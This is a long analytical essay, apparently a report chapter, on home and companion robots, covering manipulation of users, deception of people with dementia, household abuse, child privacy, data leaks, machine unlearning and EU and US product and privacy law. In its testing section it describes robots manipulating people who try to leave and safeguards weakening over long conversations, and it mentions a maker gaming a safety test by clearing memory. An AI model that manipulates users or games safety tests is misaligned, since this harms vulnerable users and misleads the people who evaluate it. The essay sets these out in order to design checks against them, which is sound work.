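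People may also follow a robot they have good reason to distrust. Robinette and colleagues (2016) staged a fire in which all 26 participants followed a guide robot through the smoke, although half had just watched it navigate badly. Some may have assumed that an experiment wouldn't put them in real danger.

The same influence can also help people. Kidd and Breazeal (2008) gave people trying to lose weight either a small robot coach, a computer program or a paper log. Those with the robot kept records for nearly twice as long as those with the paper log. Banning robots from influencing people would take away this benefit. The coach served a goal that its users had chosen, and they could put it away.

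Some people can't put a robot away because they depend on it for physical help. A disabled man who needs a robot to help him out of bed has to put up with whatever it says until he is up. Physical help should therefore never depend on listening to an offer, answering a question or renewing a subscription on the spot.

### Comfort and deception in old age

ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is a tabletop companion robot for older people who live alone. It has a moving, lamp-like head and a separate screen, and it starts conversations unprompted. New York State's Office for the Aging has given it to hundreds of residents. In 2023 the office reported that loneliness had fallen by 95% among users, who interacted with the robot more than 30 times a day.

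The figure is striking, but there was no comparison group, and people who accept a talking robot probably differ from those who refuse one. The number of interactions is also ambiguous, since a woman who talks to the robot thirty times a day might have found good company or might have stopped phoning her sister. A study could settle this by recording calls and visits before the robot arrives and for several months afterwards.

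The evidence is stronger for Paro, a furry robotic seal from Japan that moves and cries when stroked but doesn't speak. Moyle and colleagues (2017) ran a trial with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. One group had 15 minutes with Paro three times a week for ten weeks, a second had the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and a third had ordinary care.

People looked at and talked to the working Paro robot more than the switched-off one. Video recordings also showed more pleasure and less agitation with Paro than with ordinary care, but a standard questionnaire on agitation found no difference between the groups. So the robot helped somewhat, and part of the benefit may come from having something soft to hold.

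Robert and Linda Sparrow made the best-known objection to companion robots for older people in *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006). They argued that people want companions who really care about them, and a robot doesn't care about anyone. Anyone who feels loved by a robot is mistaken about something important, and a designer who relies on that mistake is deceiving them. In the Sparrows' view, such comfort doesn't improve a person's life, however pleasant it feels. They also expected institutions to use robots to save money on staff, leaving older people with even less human contact.

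Several philosophers have disagreed. Russell Blackford (2012) argued that people can enjoy a robot pet without holding false beliefs about it, much as they enjoy a novel. Andreas Matthias (2015) argued that a robot may sometimes deceive a patient if this serves the patient's interests and autonomy. John Danaher (2020) distinguished a robot that seems to have feelings it lacks from one that hides an ability, and considered the second much worse. By that standard, a robot seal that secretly recorded conversations would be much worse than an ordinary Paro, which only seems to have feelings.

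Blackford's reply is convincing for a retired teacher who knows exactly what ElliQ is, but less so for someone with advanced dementia, who may believe that the robot seal is alive and worry about feeding it. The Sparrows are right that this person is mistaken, but a carer who takes the seal away for that reason may only cause distress. The objection about staff doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, and it seems stronger. A care home that buys robots should have to show that residents get as much time with people as before.

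Deception is more serious when a robot can speak. Suppose that a widow with dementia asks a robot every evening when her husband will be home. Telling her each time that he is dead could make her grieve again, but "He'll be back soon" is a lie that may keep her waiting for him. The robot could ask her what he was like, and her family and carers could decide in advance what it should say if she insists. It should never imitate his voice. Daily Voice reports that some AI toys on Amazon already offered to copy a family member's voice.

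### When one member of the household controls the robot

Someone in the home can also use a robot to manipulate another person there. Murray and colleagues found that Curio lets parents write a prompt that shapes what its toy knows and how it behaves, and that FoloToy lets them choose the toy's opening line. Most parents would presumably use these features for harmless purposes, such as having the toy talk about dinosaurs. But a father in a custody dispute could have a toy that his daughter sees as a friend ask her every night why her mother is always angry.

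Adults are also at risk. A man could use a home robot's cameras and schedule to check when his partner goes out, or have the robot question her when she comes back. A grandson who manages his grandmother's robot could have it praise him to her and hint that her daughter is after her money. There seem to be no published cases like these involving a home robot, but people have used simpler devices in similar ways. Abuse victims, lawyers and shelter workers interviewed by the New York Times for *Thermostats, Locks and Lights* (2018) described partners controlling smart locks, speakers and thermostats to frighten or watch the people inside.

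The usual security model protects the account holder from outsiders, so it doesn't help when the account holder is the abuser. Every person in the home should be able to see who is watching or speaking through the robot, and to stop it without a password. The robot should refuse hidden instructions to change what somebody believes about another member of the household. If it delivers a message for someone, it should say who sent it. Recording who set each rule, as Tsai and colleagues propose, would also help a victim show what had happened, provided the abuser can't delete the record.

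These protections can conflict with care. If a man with dementia turns off the robot's camera and then leaves the house at night, his wife may not find out until morning. A court or a doctor might have to decide whether she may override his choice. The robot's software shouldn't make that decision by treating whoever bought the robot as the person in charge.

### Requirements a tester could check

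The first requirement is that no training signal may reward use time or substitutes for it, such as daily logins or renewed subscriptions. Approval from the person the robot is trying to please needs the same scrutiny. An auditor can check this only by seeing how the maker trains the robot, but an outside tester can measure how long conversations last after someone says goodbye. If the median rises from 20 seconds to 90 after an update, the maker should have to explain why before releasing the update more widely.

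Appeals at parting are easier to test. When someone wants to leave, the robot should acknowledge it and end the interaction. It shouldn't mention its own feelings, offer a reward, suggest another activity, follow the person or block their way. Testers could say goodbye in 300 different ways and have two people judge the robot's replies on video, since a transcript would miss facial expressions such as Miko 3's frightened face. No failures in 300 goodbyes would rule out a failure rate above about 1%. The test should include users who have told the robot they are lonely, because a robot that manipulates only vulnerable people would otherwise pass.

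A toy's limits on dangerous and sexual topics have to hold for as long as a child might talk to it. Even if the limits don't weaken, a longer conversation gives them more chances to fail. If each exchange has a 0.5% chance of a failure, a five-exchange test would find a problem about 2.5% of the time. An hour-long conversation at two exchanges a minute has 120 exchanges, and the chance of at least one failure rises to about 45%. The real risk may be higher, because OpenAI has acknowledged that a model's safeguards can degrade as a conversation grows. Testers should run hour-long conversations that begin innocently and move towards a forbidden topic in small steps. Running 300 of them takes 300 hours, or 30 hours with ten toys tested at the same time.

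A manufacturer could make the test easier to pass by clearing the conversation every few minutes, but the toy would then lose the story a child is telling it. The manufacturer could instead add a separate filter that checks each reply without access to the friendly conversation before it. The filter would catch an explicit answer, but it could miss a request that is dangerous only because of what came earlier.

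A robot shouldn't keep secrets from the people responsible for a child's care. It should never suggest a secret, and if a child asks it to keep one, it should say that it can't promise to. Testers can check this by asking for secrecy in a few hundred ways, about harmless things like a birthday present as well as a stranger online. The robot shouldn't report every surprise to the family, though, because children would soon stop telling it things.

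### A child's secrets and a parent's oversight

Parents can't protect a child from a manipulative robot if they don't know what it says. Murray and colleagues report that Curio's app gave parents full transcripts of their child's conversations as they happened, while Miko's gave only a summary of activities. Neither app alerted parents when a worrying subject came up, so they had to read everything or risk missing it.

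Giving parents full transcripts may be reasonable for a four-year-old, but it is harder to justify for a twelve-year-old who asks about puberty or wonders whether they are gay. Many of the twelve-year-olds in the closet experiment were willing to trust the robot with a secret. If the robot passes everything to a parent without the child knowing, it deceives the child for the parent's benefit.

The hardest case is when a child tells the robot that a parent is hurting them. A transcript would show that parent what the child said and could put the child in more danger. Hiding the conversation from both parents might leave the child without help. If the robot reported such statements to the authorities automatically, a misheard word or a game with dolls could trigger a report.

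A reasonable compromise would let parents see less as the child gets older. Parents of young children could read whole conversations, while parents of older ones would get a general summary and an alert about serious danger. The robot could tell every child, in words they understand, what their parents can see. If a child describes abuse by someone who can read the transcripts, the robot should leave that part out of the app, encourage the child to tell a trusted adult outside the home, and offer to connect them to a child helpline. This is an exception to the rule against secrets from carers, and the maker should explain it to parents before they buy the robot. A manipulative robot could misuse this exception to hide its own behaviour, so an independent reviewer would need to see samples of what it withheld.

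Older people need a different privacy default. A 78-year-old who can make her own decisions is entitled to keep secrets from her children, even if they paid for the robot. If she later develops dementia, a carer may need to know that she has stopped eating, but not necessarily what she says about her marriage. She could choose what to share while she still understands the choice, and the robot could ask her again from time to time.

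## Cameras, microphones and remote operators in the home

Besides parents, the people who may see what a child does in front of a home robot include other members of the household, the maker's employees and contractors, and sometimes a hacker. A walking robot needs cameras to avoid stepping on a toddler, so removing them isn't a solution. Privacy depends on where the images go after the robot has used them.

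### One recording, from the camera to the model

Suppose a humanoid robot is folding towels when a six-year-old runs in from the bath to grab one. If the maker uses fleet learning, ten seconds of video and sound of the scene may go through up to seven steps, depending on the maker.

| Step | What happens to the clip | Who can see or hear it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Cameras and microphones turn the scene into data | Anyone who has broken into the robot |
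| Local processing | Onboard software detects the child, steers around them and decides whether to keep the clip | Anyone watching live through the owner's app |
| Upload | The robot sends the clip to the maker's servers | The maker, and its cloud provider if that company holds the encryption keys |
| Teleoperation or labelling | An operator watches live, or a labeller later marks the towel, the child and the robot's mistake | The operator or labeller, and anyone they send a screenshot to |
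| Storage | The maker keeps the clip for training and for investigating accidents | Staff with access, police with a warrant, intruders |
| Training | Software adjusts the model's weights to fit the clip | Usually nobody, but every robot receives the new weights |
| Deletion | The maker erases the clip, its labels and its backups | Nobody, if the maker finds every copy |

A robot's cameras produce too much video to upload all of it, so software has to choose which moments to send. 1X's *NEO* product page lists 8.85 megapixels for each of the robot's two cameras. At 90 images a second and one byte per pixel, the cameras produce about 5.7 terabytes an hour, or 57 gigabytes an hour after hundredfold compression.

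A model learns much more from a clip of a wet child running under the robot's arm than from one of the robot folding its five-hundredth towel. Software that picks the most useful clips could therefore pick some of the most private ones. No home robot maker appears to have published its rule for choosing clips.

At 1X, the same people may operate the robots and label the recordings. According to 1X's job advert *Robot Operator, Swing Shift*, operators will work in the laboratory at first and later in customers' homes. They also annotate training data and report faults with timestamps, a video or screenshot, and a description of the task. An engineer may need the screenshot to fix the fault, but it is easy to copy. A maker could blur people before anyone takes a screenshot and delete the image when the engineer closes the report.

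### Why learning makes the conflict sharper

A robot that learns has a reason to keep camera images that another robot could discard after using them to avoid an obstacle. Menik and Jayalath describe a "data flywheel" in which a companion robot keeps exploring and interacting when it has no task, so that it also collects training data between tasks. They point out that the same sensing makes the information more sensitive, and list open questions about what to collect, how long to keep it and how to protect bystanders.

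Some safety measures need household data as well. Experience replay depends on stored examples of earlier tasks, and the maker can't investigate an injury without some record of what the robot saw.

A maker can avoid part of this conflict by replaying recordings from paid volunteers and by staging dangerous situations with dummies in a laboratory. It could also let each robot learn on board without uploading anything, but it would then have to give up central testing.

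Another option is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one household can affect the model. In its simplest form, it requires

$$P(\mathcal{A}(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\mathcal{A}(D') \in S)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the training process, $D$ and $D'$ are two datasets that differ only in one household's recordings, and $S$ is any set of models that training might produce. With $\varepsilon = 1$, including a family's recordings can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. Somebody who studies the finished model therefore learns little about whether that family was in the data.

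The same limit hides rare hazards. If only one home has a stair gate that confuses the robot, a model trained this way has to behave almost as it would without that home's data. The maker would have to learn about the gate another way, for instance by asking the family to report it and building a copy in the laboratory.

### What people worry about

In *Is it always watching?* (2025), Bell, Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 19 American adults about social robots at home. All of them owned a smart home device and had used an AI chatbot. The researchers said they were helping a company, and described a robot that combined the features of five products on sale, such as visual recognition and mapping. Participants imagined buying it for themselves, a child, an older relative or a whole household, and using it for education, medicine or therapy. The interviewers didn't mention privacy until the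 last part of the interview.

Nearly every participant raised a privacy concern. Most worried little about a robot for themselves, but most worried about one for a child. One mother didn't want a robot recording her daughter getting changed. About half worried that a shared robot would leak their information to others in the household. Some disliked the data collection but thought it was inevitable.

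Participants wanted lights or sounds that showed when the robot was recording, a way to review and delete recordings, and covers or a switch for the sensors. Those worried about children most often asked for parental controls, and one wanted the robot to ask permission before using a child's image. Asking every time the robot saw the child would be too disruptive, so it could instead store clips of the child on board and upload only those that a parent approves at the end of the day.

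Only a few participants worried about the robot's ability to move, and nobody mentioned that its AI model could memorise personal information. One participant expected HIPAA, the US health privacy law, to protect medical data, but it would do so only if the robot came from an organisation the law covers, such as a hospital or insurer. A maker therefore can't assume that a customer who clicks "agree" understands the risks.

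Nineteen interviews can reveal concerns but are too few to measure how common they are, and the adults interviewed were imagining what children and older people would want. The interviews also took place in early 2024, before 1X put NEO on sale. People might worry more about a robot's movement if it could open their drawers.

A larger but less careful poll suggests many people feel torn. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) reports 870 responses from the site's WhatsApp followers about a robot that learns from data in their homes. About 47% were unsure but liked the idea of a housekeeping robot, 39% called it awful and a total breach of privacy, and 6% were happy to let it train there. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the public.

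### People who never agreed

A five-year-old who comes over to play hasn't agreed to be filmed, and the child's parents may not know that the host family has a robot. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) define "you" as the person placing the order, and only that person confirms that they have read the company's privacy policy and consent to it.

1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day before NEO went on sale, covers information such as contact details, payments and website visits. It doesn't mention video or sound from a robot. Buyers will have to accept separate terms of sale, which may cover video and sound, but a visitor to the home won't see either document.

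A paid carer who comes each morning to wash a disabled woman could refuse to work near the robot, but might lose the job. The owner could also use the recordings to check how long the carer took. The woman has the most to lose from a leak, but she may still want the camera on because it could protect her from abuse. She should decide whether it is on, and the robot should leave the room during intimate care unless she asks it to stay.

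A robot that stops recording when it sees an unfamiliar face must first compare that face with stored ones, so it analyses a visitor's face before the visitor can object. A guest mode that the owner switches on avoids this, but owners will forget to use it. A safer default is for the robot to discard any clip that contains a person unless everyone in it (or, for a child, a parent) has agreed to its use.

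Covering the cameras for privacy works for a toy on a shelf, but a humanoid should sit down first because it won't be able to see a crawling baby. While it's moving, it could use a private mode in which the onboard computer uses images to steer and discards them within about a second. A tester can check this by measuring how much data leaves the robot in private mode, then searching its storage for images. Any visitor should be able to turn the mode on by asking, without an account or password.

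### Who can look through NEO

Fortune (2025) reports that 1X's NEO performed no tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that 1X sees teleoperation as a short-term measure. Early owners may still need a lot of it.

*NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (Unpublished, 2025) lists the company's rules for operating NEO remotely. An operator, who works in the United States, can't take control without the owner's approval or send the robot into rooms the owner has marked off-limits. The company can blur people so that the operator doesn't see them, and the lights around NEO's ears change colour during a session. Owners also choose the time and the tasks in an app, according to The Jerusalem Post.

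The rules on owner approval and coloured lights are good, but each has gaps. An owner who approves a session for four o'clock may not know who will be at home then. A visitor won't know what the lights mean, and a blind person can't see them. The robot should therefore announce the session aloud when it starts, and anyone present should be able to end it.

No-go areas keep the robot out of a room, but its camera can still see people inside through an open door. Blurring people in the video protects them better, but the software has to detect a person before it can blur them. At 30 images a second, each camera records 18,000 images in a ten-minute session. If the software misses someone in 1% of them, 180 images show that person clearly. Blurring people also doesn't hide a child's voice or a letter on the table. The blur should leave a person's outline visible so that the operator can avoid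 hitting them with the robot.

1X also advertises a feature that lets owners pilot NEO from anywhere in the world with a phone and a virtual reality headset. The rules for employees don't cover owners, but the same announcement and right to stop the session should apply when an owner is watching through the robot's cameras.

According to TechRadar, 1X's FAQ says the company uses data from real tasks to improve NEO, doesn't sell the data or use it to profile owners, and lets owners opt out. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, was blunter, telling the Wall Street Journal that buyers accept a "social contract" because the company needs their data to improve NEO. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* describes this as a sliding scale, on which owners who share more data get a robot that works better.

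A family that shares no recordings can reasonably wait longer for a new way to fold shirts, but it should still get fixes for dangerous faults. The default setting also matters, because an opt-out system collects data from every household that never opens the settings. No deliveries to customers have been confirmed, so nobody outside the company can yet say how well any of these rules work.

### Images and conversations that got out

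In 2022, MIT Technology Review obtained 15 screenshots taken by test Roomba vacuums in 2020, including one of a woman on a toilet and one of a boy lying on a hallway floor. Roomba's maker, iRobot, had sent the images to Scale AI, a data-labelling company whose workers in Venezuela posted them in private online groups. The number of people affected is unknown, but iRobot said it had shared more than two million images with Scale.

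iRobot said these were development robots with special hardware and software, not ones sold to customers, and that the testers had agreed in writing to send it video. It ended its relationship with the provider that had leaked the images. Several testers later told the magazine they felt misled because they hadn't realised that people would look at the recordings. Nobody hacked anything in this case. The images leaked from a step that many learning robots rely on.

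Ecovacs vacuums were hijacked by strangers in several American cities in May 2024, Australia's ABC News found.

In Minnesota, a hacker watched a family through the camera on their Ecovacs robot, drove it around and shouted racist abuse through its speaker in front of the owner's teenage son. The total number of victims is unknown. Ecovacs blamed passwords that customers had reused from other websites, and promised to release a security update for that model in November. Researchers had publicly demonstrated a weakness in the camera's protection in December 2023, five months before the attacks.

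The flaw in DJI's Romo vacuum was larger in scale. The Verge reported in February 2026 that a customer, Sammy Azdoufal, had tried to steer his own vacuum with a game controller and found that he could reach about 7,000 others in 24 countries. He could get live video, sound and floor plans, because DJI's servers didn't properly check which robots a user was allowed to access. The 7,000 figure covers homes that were open to an intruder, whether or not anyone watched them. DJI said it had found the problem itself in late January, and it released fixes on 8 and 10 February.

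AI toys can expose what children say as well as how they look. In January 2026, WIRED reported that two security researchers had opened more than 50,000 conversations between children and toys made by Bondu. Anyone with a Google account could log in to the website that held them. The records also included children's names, birth dates and family details. WIRED didn't give the number of children. Bondu took the site down within minutes, restored it the next day with proper login checks, and said it had found no sign that anyone else had looked.

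Better passwords would have helped only some of these families. A maker can limit the damage from all four kinds of failure by collecting less data and deleting it sooner, because a deleted conversation can't be leaked. If recordings stay in the home, an intruder has to break into robots one at a time instead of reaching thousands through one server. Makers also have cybersecurity duties under product law.

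### Deleting a recording but not its effects

When a family deletes a clip, the model that trained on it stays the same. Training changes the weights in many small steps, so after $T$ steps they are

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla L_t(\theta_{t-1})$$

where $L_t$ is the error on the examples used at step $t$. The family's clip contributed to one or more of these steps. The maker can't simply subtract them, because every later step started from weights that the clip had already changed. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer, told TechRadar that once a company has trained a model on someone's sensitive data, it is "virtually impossible to completely unwind".

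The risk that a robot's model will reveal images from its training data depends on what the model outputs. A policy that outputs only joint movements is unlikely to reveal what a child looks like. A model that generates video is more worrying, because Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered close copies of training photographs from image generators. NEO's newest model generates video, so it could in principle reproduce part of somebody's living room. Nobody appears to have published a test of this.

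The surest way to remove a clip's influence is to retrain the model from scratch without it, but doing this for every deletion request would be far too expensive. A cheaper exact method divides the data into groups and trains a separate model on each. If 10,000 homes are split evenly into 100 groups, deleting one clip requires retraining only one model, on data from 100 homes. But the robot then has to combine the outputs of 100 models. If half of them would steer left around a chair and half would steer right, averaging them would steer the robot into the chair.

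Machine unlearning instead edits the model after training. *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) tested this on OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model. It started with three sets of examples: behaviour to forget, behaviour to keep, and cases that resemble the first set but that the edit should not change. For example, if the robot should forget how to respond to one object, the last set might contain objects that look like it.

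The software then looks for the parts of the model to change. For each layer $l$ of the language and action part, it calculates

$$\text{Sig}(l) = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{\theta_l} L_{\text{forget}} \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_{\theta_l} L_{\text{retain}} \rVert + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A high score means that changing the layer affects the unwanted behaviour much more than the rest. A similar score picks layers in the visual encoder and in the projector, which connects vision to language.

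Small add-on weights in these layers then go through training that minimises

$$L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_{\text{feat}} L_{\text{feat}} - \lambda_f L_{\text{forget}} - \lambda_m L_{\text{mismatch}}$$

$L_{\text{retain}}$ is the error on the behaviour to keep, and $L_{\text{feat}}$ measures unwanted changes in how the model represents images. Because of the minus signs, training increases the error on the behaviour to forget and pushes the new model's outputs on that behaviour away from the old model's. If the robot still hasn't forgotten enough, the software edits another layer.

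| OpenVLA after unlearning | Tasks completed | Unsafe or disallowed behaviour | The same after 4-bit compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only increasing the error on the forget set | 40% | 5% | 16% |
| Negative preference optimisation, an earlier method | 74% | 8% | 13% |
| VLA-Forget | 78% | 5% | 8% |
| VLA-Forget on the visual encoder alone | 65% | 12% | not reported |

Editing only the visual encoder left more than twice as much unwanted behaviour as editing all three parts, which suggests that the model stores such behaviour in several places. Makers often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely so that it can run on the robot. Compression brought back some of the unwanted behaviour for every method in the table with a reported figure. NEO's computer is designed to handle 4-bit numbers, although 1X hasn't said that NEO's policy uses them.

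For a family that wants its data removed, the main weakness of Ranjan and Polyzou's experiment is that it tested only whether the robot still behaved in the old way. They leave open whether their method removes the underlying knowledge or mainly suppresses it, and they describe the method as approximate, with no guarantee of erasure. A maker shouldn't tell a parent on this evidence that their child's data has been removed from the model.

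They also warn that repeated deletions could gradually damage the model. If 1% of 10,000 households asked for deletion each month, the maker would have 100 requests to handle. It could process them together, but the new version would still need to pass the release gate. This check is especially important if the deleted clips showed the robot stopping for a toddler, because the new version might do that less reliably. Asking for permission before training is much easier than removing a recording's effects afterwards.

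### What data-protection law requires

The main American law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires online services to get a parent's verified consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. The Federal Trade Commission amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

The amended rule counts voiceprints and face templates as personal information. It bans companies from keeping children's data indefinitely and requires a written security programme and a published retention policy. A company also needs separate consent to disclose a child's data to a third party, unless the service depends on the disclosure. The FTC said disclosing data to train AI doesn't qualify for that exception. But a maker that trains its own model may not be disclosing anything, so much of fleet learning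 could fall outside the consent requirement.

COPPA applies to services directed at children, and to others only if the company actually knows it is collecting a child's data. It clearly covers an AI toy but may not cover a humanoid sold to adults. Bell and colleagues also point out that COPPA restricts data collected *from* children but not data collected *about* them. It might therefore not apply when a robot films a visiting child while vacuuming, though it would if the robot asked the child's name.

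State laws fill some of the gaps. TechRadar notes that Sony couldn't sell its AIBO robot dog in Illinois because of the state's law on biometric information. But only 20 states had general privacy laws in April 2025.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects everyone the robot records, including visitors. It exempts people who process data for purely household purposes, but not the company that receives the recordings. The company needs a legal basis for each use. If it relies on consent, people must be able to refuse, and to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. For online services offered directly to children, a parent must consent if the child is under 16, though some countries set the age as low as 13. Recognising people by their faces usually requires explicit consent.

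Instead of relying on consent, a maker could argue that it has a legitimate interest in training a safer robot. It would have to weigh this against the interests of the people recorded, and the law gives children's interests particular weight. Filming a room briefly to avoid a collision is easy to defend on this basis, but keeping the video for years is much harder.

The GDPR also requires an impact assessment before any data processing that is likely to put people at high risk. A robot with cameras that learns in family homes would almost certainly need one. The maker must describe what it will do with the data, show that this is necessary, and explain how it will reduce the risks. If the risk remains high, the maker must consult the regulator before processing starts. It must also review the assessment when the risk changes, for example if an update starts uploading sound as well as video.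 Jang and colleagues say 1X will expand beyond its mainly American market from 2027, so these duties could soon apply to NEO.

In September 2025, the US government accused Apitor, a Chinese company that sells programmable robots for children aged 6 to 14, of letting another company's software collect children's locations through its app without their parents' consent. The settlement included a $500,000 penalty, which the government suspended because Apitor couldn't pay. A penalty that a small toymaker can't pay is a weak deterrent, and regulators impose it only after the data has been collected.

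An order to destroy a model could hurt a company more than a fine. In 2023 the FTC accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera business, of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos, and of using videos to train algorithms without proper consent. Ring had to pay $5.8 million and delete the models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. European regulators can also order a company to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed data, according to a 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board. A robot maker in that position would need complete training records and an older, lawful version of the model to go back to.

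## What product law requires of a robot that changes after sale

Product law mostly judges a product as it was when the maker first sold it. This works for a kettle, which changes only through wear, but works badly for a humanoid robot that passes every test in March and, after retraining in September, hands a toddler a bottle of bleach. Under the European Union's 1985 liability directive, a maker can avoid paying compensation by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. That defence protects makers from paying for damage done to a product after it leaves their hands, but here the maker would have caused the change by retraining the robot.

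The EU has done the most to close this gap, through six laws with different starting dates.

| EU law | What it adds for a robot that changes | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | Makers must consider learning functions when they assess safety | Applies since December 2024 |
| Machinery Regulation | Limits on what learning may change, and logs | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
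| AI Act | A ban on exploiting age or disability, and duties for high-risk AI | Ban applies since February 2025; high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security updates throughout a support period | Duty to report attacks applies since September 2026; most other duties from December 2027 |
| Toy Safety Regulation | Safety assessments that include mental health | In force, but applies only from August 2030 |
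| Product Liability Directive | Compensation for harm caused by learning or updates | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

### Europe's general safety rule

The General Product Safety Regulation applies to consumer products and risks that no more specific EU law covers. Before selling a robot, the maker must assess its risks, including those from its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". The maker must also consider children, older people and people with disabilities. The robot has to be safe for as long as people actually use it, so if it stores memories, the maker should consider whether it will still be safe after two years of storing them.

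The regulation doesn't specify how to test any of this, so one maker could run 30,000 trials while another could write a few pages of reasoning. An authority that found the second assessment inadequate would have to show why.

If a maker has reason to believe that a robot it has sold is dangerous, it must fix the problem, warn owners and tell the authorities. In a recall, the maker normally has to offer owners at least two of three remedies: repair, replacement or a refund. Returning every robot to an earlier software version might count as a repair if that version is still safe.

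If another company changes the product with software that creates a new risk the original assessment didn't foresee, that company takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part it changed, or for the whole product if the change affects all of it. Owners who modify a robot for their own use are exempt. For example, a father who rewrites the prompt of his daughter's AI toy doesn't become its manufacturer, even if the toy then frightens her.

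### Whether a home humanoid counts as machinery

The Machinery Regulation has the most specific rules on learning. Makers of machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must include in their risk assessment the hazards that could arise as that behaviour develops in the way they intended. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time.

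The regulation also forbids changes to the machine's settings or rules, including changes made during learning, if they could create a hazard. A frozen safety layer would be a natural way to comply. The machine must keep records of new versions of its safety software for five years and data on its safety-related decisions for one year. These records are for showing authorities that the machine complies, so the regulation gives an injured child's parents no right to see them.

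An independent body has to assess any machine-learning system that performs a safety function, such as detecting people so that the machine can stop. A maker can avoid this assessment by using conventional software and sensors instead. This gives makers a reason to keep machine learning out of safety functions, but if they do, perhaps nobody outside the company will examine the policy that chooses the robot's movements.

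Planned updates get lighter treatment than unplanned ones. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" is responsible for a new assessment, but the term covers only changes that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan. Monthly retraining that the manufacturer described in advance may therefore not count. The FDA reviews plans for such updates to medical devices, but in Europe manufacturers review their own plans for most machines.

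These requirements may not apply to a home robot at all, because the regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. A robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. The European Commission's guide to the older machinery directive, which has a similar exclusion, describes household appliances as those for housekeeping jobs such as washing, cleaning and cooking. A robot vacuum clearly fits that description, and a humanoid that loads the dishwasher might too, but one that helps a disabled man out of bed seems much less like an appliance. No court appears to have decided the question.

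If humanoids count as household appliances, a robot sold to a hotel would need learning limits and logs, but the same model sold for home use would not. The home robot would still be subject to the basic safety rules for radio equipment and the general duty to assess learning. The Commission could remove the doubt about classification by stating that a walking robot strong enough to injure someone is machinery wherever it is used.

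### Exploitation and high-risk AI

The AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system seriously distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It covers a system's effect as well as its objective, so it can apply to a robot that learns to manipulate people because it was trained on usage or approval, even if the maker didn't intend this. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

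The ban's requirement of "significant harm" is difficult to apply. The Commission's 2025 guidelines give the example of an AI toy that encourages children to attempt increasingly risky challenges in return for digital rewards. A robot that persuaded a woman with dementia to spend her savings would probably break the ban as well. A toy that looks sad when a child leaves probably wouldn't, unless somebody could show that this significantly harmed the child over time, and no study has measured that effect.

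The act's stricter duties cover high-risk systems, including those that infer emotions from a person's face or voice, as a companion robot might, and AI safety components in certain regulated products that already need an independent assessment. High-risk systems that keep learning must have safeguards against feedback loops, in which a system's outputs bias the data it later learns from. One example is a robot that grows rougher because a child laughs at its rough play.

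Under the act's own version of an approved change plan, future changes that a provider describes in its first assessment don't trigger a new assessment. Lawmakers postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as emotion recognition and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until those dates, makers may follow them voluntarily, but authorities can't enforce them.

### Security updates without new behaviour

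The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected products to handle security flaws throughout a support period, which must normally last at least five years. Where technically feasible, they must provide security updates separately from updates that add features. A family with a learning robot could then fix a flaw that lets strangers use its camera, without also accepting a retrained control policy. The two updates would be harder to separate if the flaw were in the policy itself.

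The "important" products that need a stricter security assessment include home security cameras, baby monitors and connected toys that talk or film. The list does not name humanoid robots, although a humanoid has more cameras than most toys and can open doors. A maker might still have to treat its robot as important if the robot's core function matches a listed category, such as a virtual assistant for the home.

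Since September 2026, makers have had to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The flaw in DJI's vacuums might not have triggered this duty if the customer who found it was the only person who got in, because that customer meant no harm. Older security requirements for internet-connected radio equipment have applied since August 2025 and cover part of the gap until December 2027.

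### Toys and compensation

Europe's current toy rules, which date from 2009, require toys not to endanger children's health or safety when children use them in foreseeable ways. Lawmakers wrote them before toys could hold a conversation. The new Toy Safety Regulation, which applies from August 2030, covers products for play by children under 14 and requires makers to consider mental health where relevant.

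The new Product Liability Directive takes effect much sooner and changes the outcome of the bleach example. When deciding whether a robot was defective, a court must consider the effect of the robot's ability to keep learning. If the maker still controls the robot through updates, the court can judge the robot as it was when that control ended, which may be years after the sale. The maker can't use the old defence if the defect came from its own update or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. According to the directive's preamble, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

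The law also makes it easier for families to prove a defect. An injured person still has to show that the robot was defective and caused the harm, but few parents could find a defect by examining a model's billions of weights. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence such as training records and test results. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is at least likely.

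Makers can still argue in their defence that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although some countries may not allow this. For a robot that the maker keeps updating, that knowledge includes anything researchers discover while the maker still controls it. A maker that ignored published experiments on robots losing their caution would therefore find this defence hard to use.

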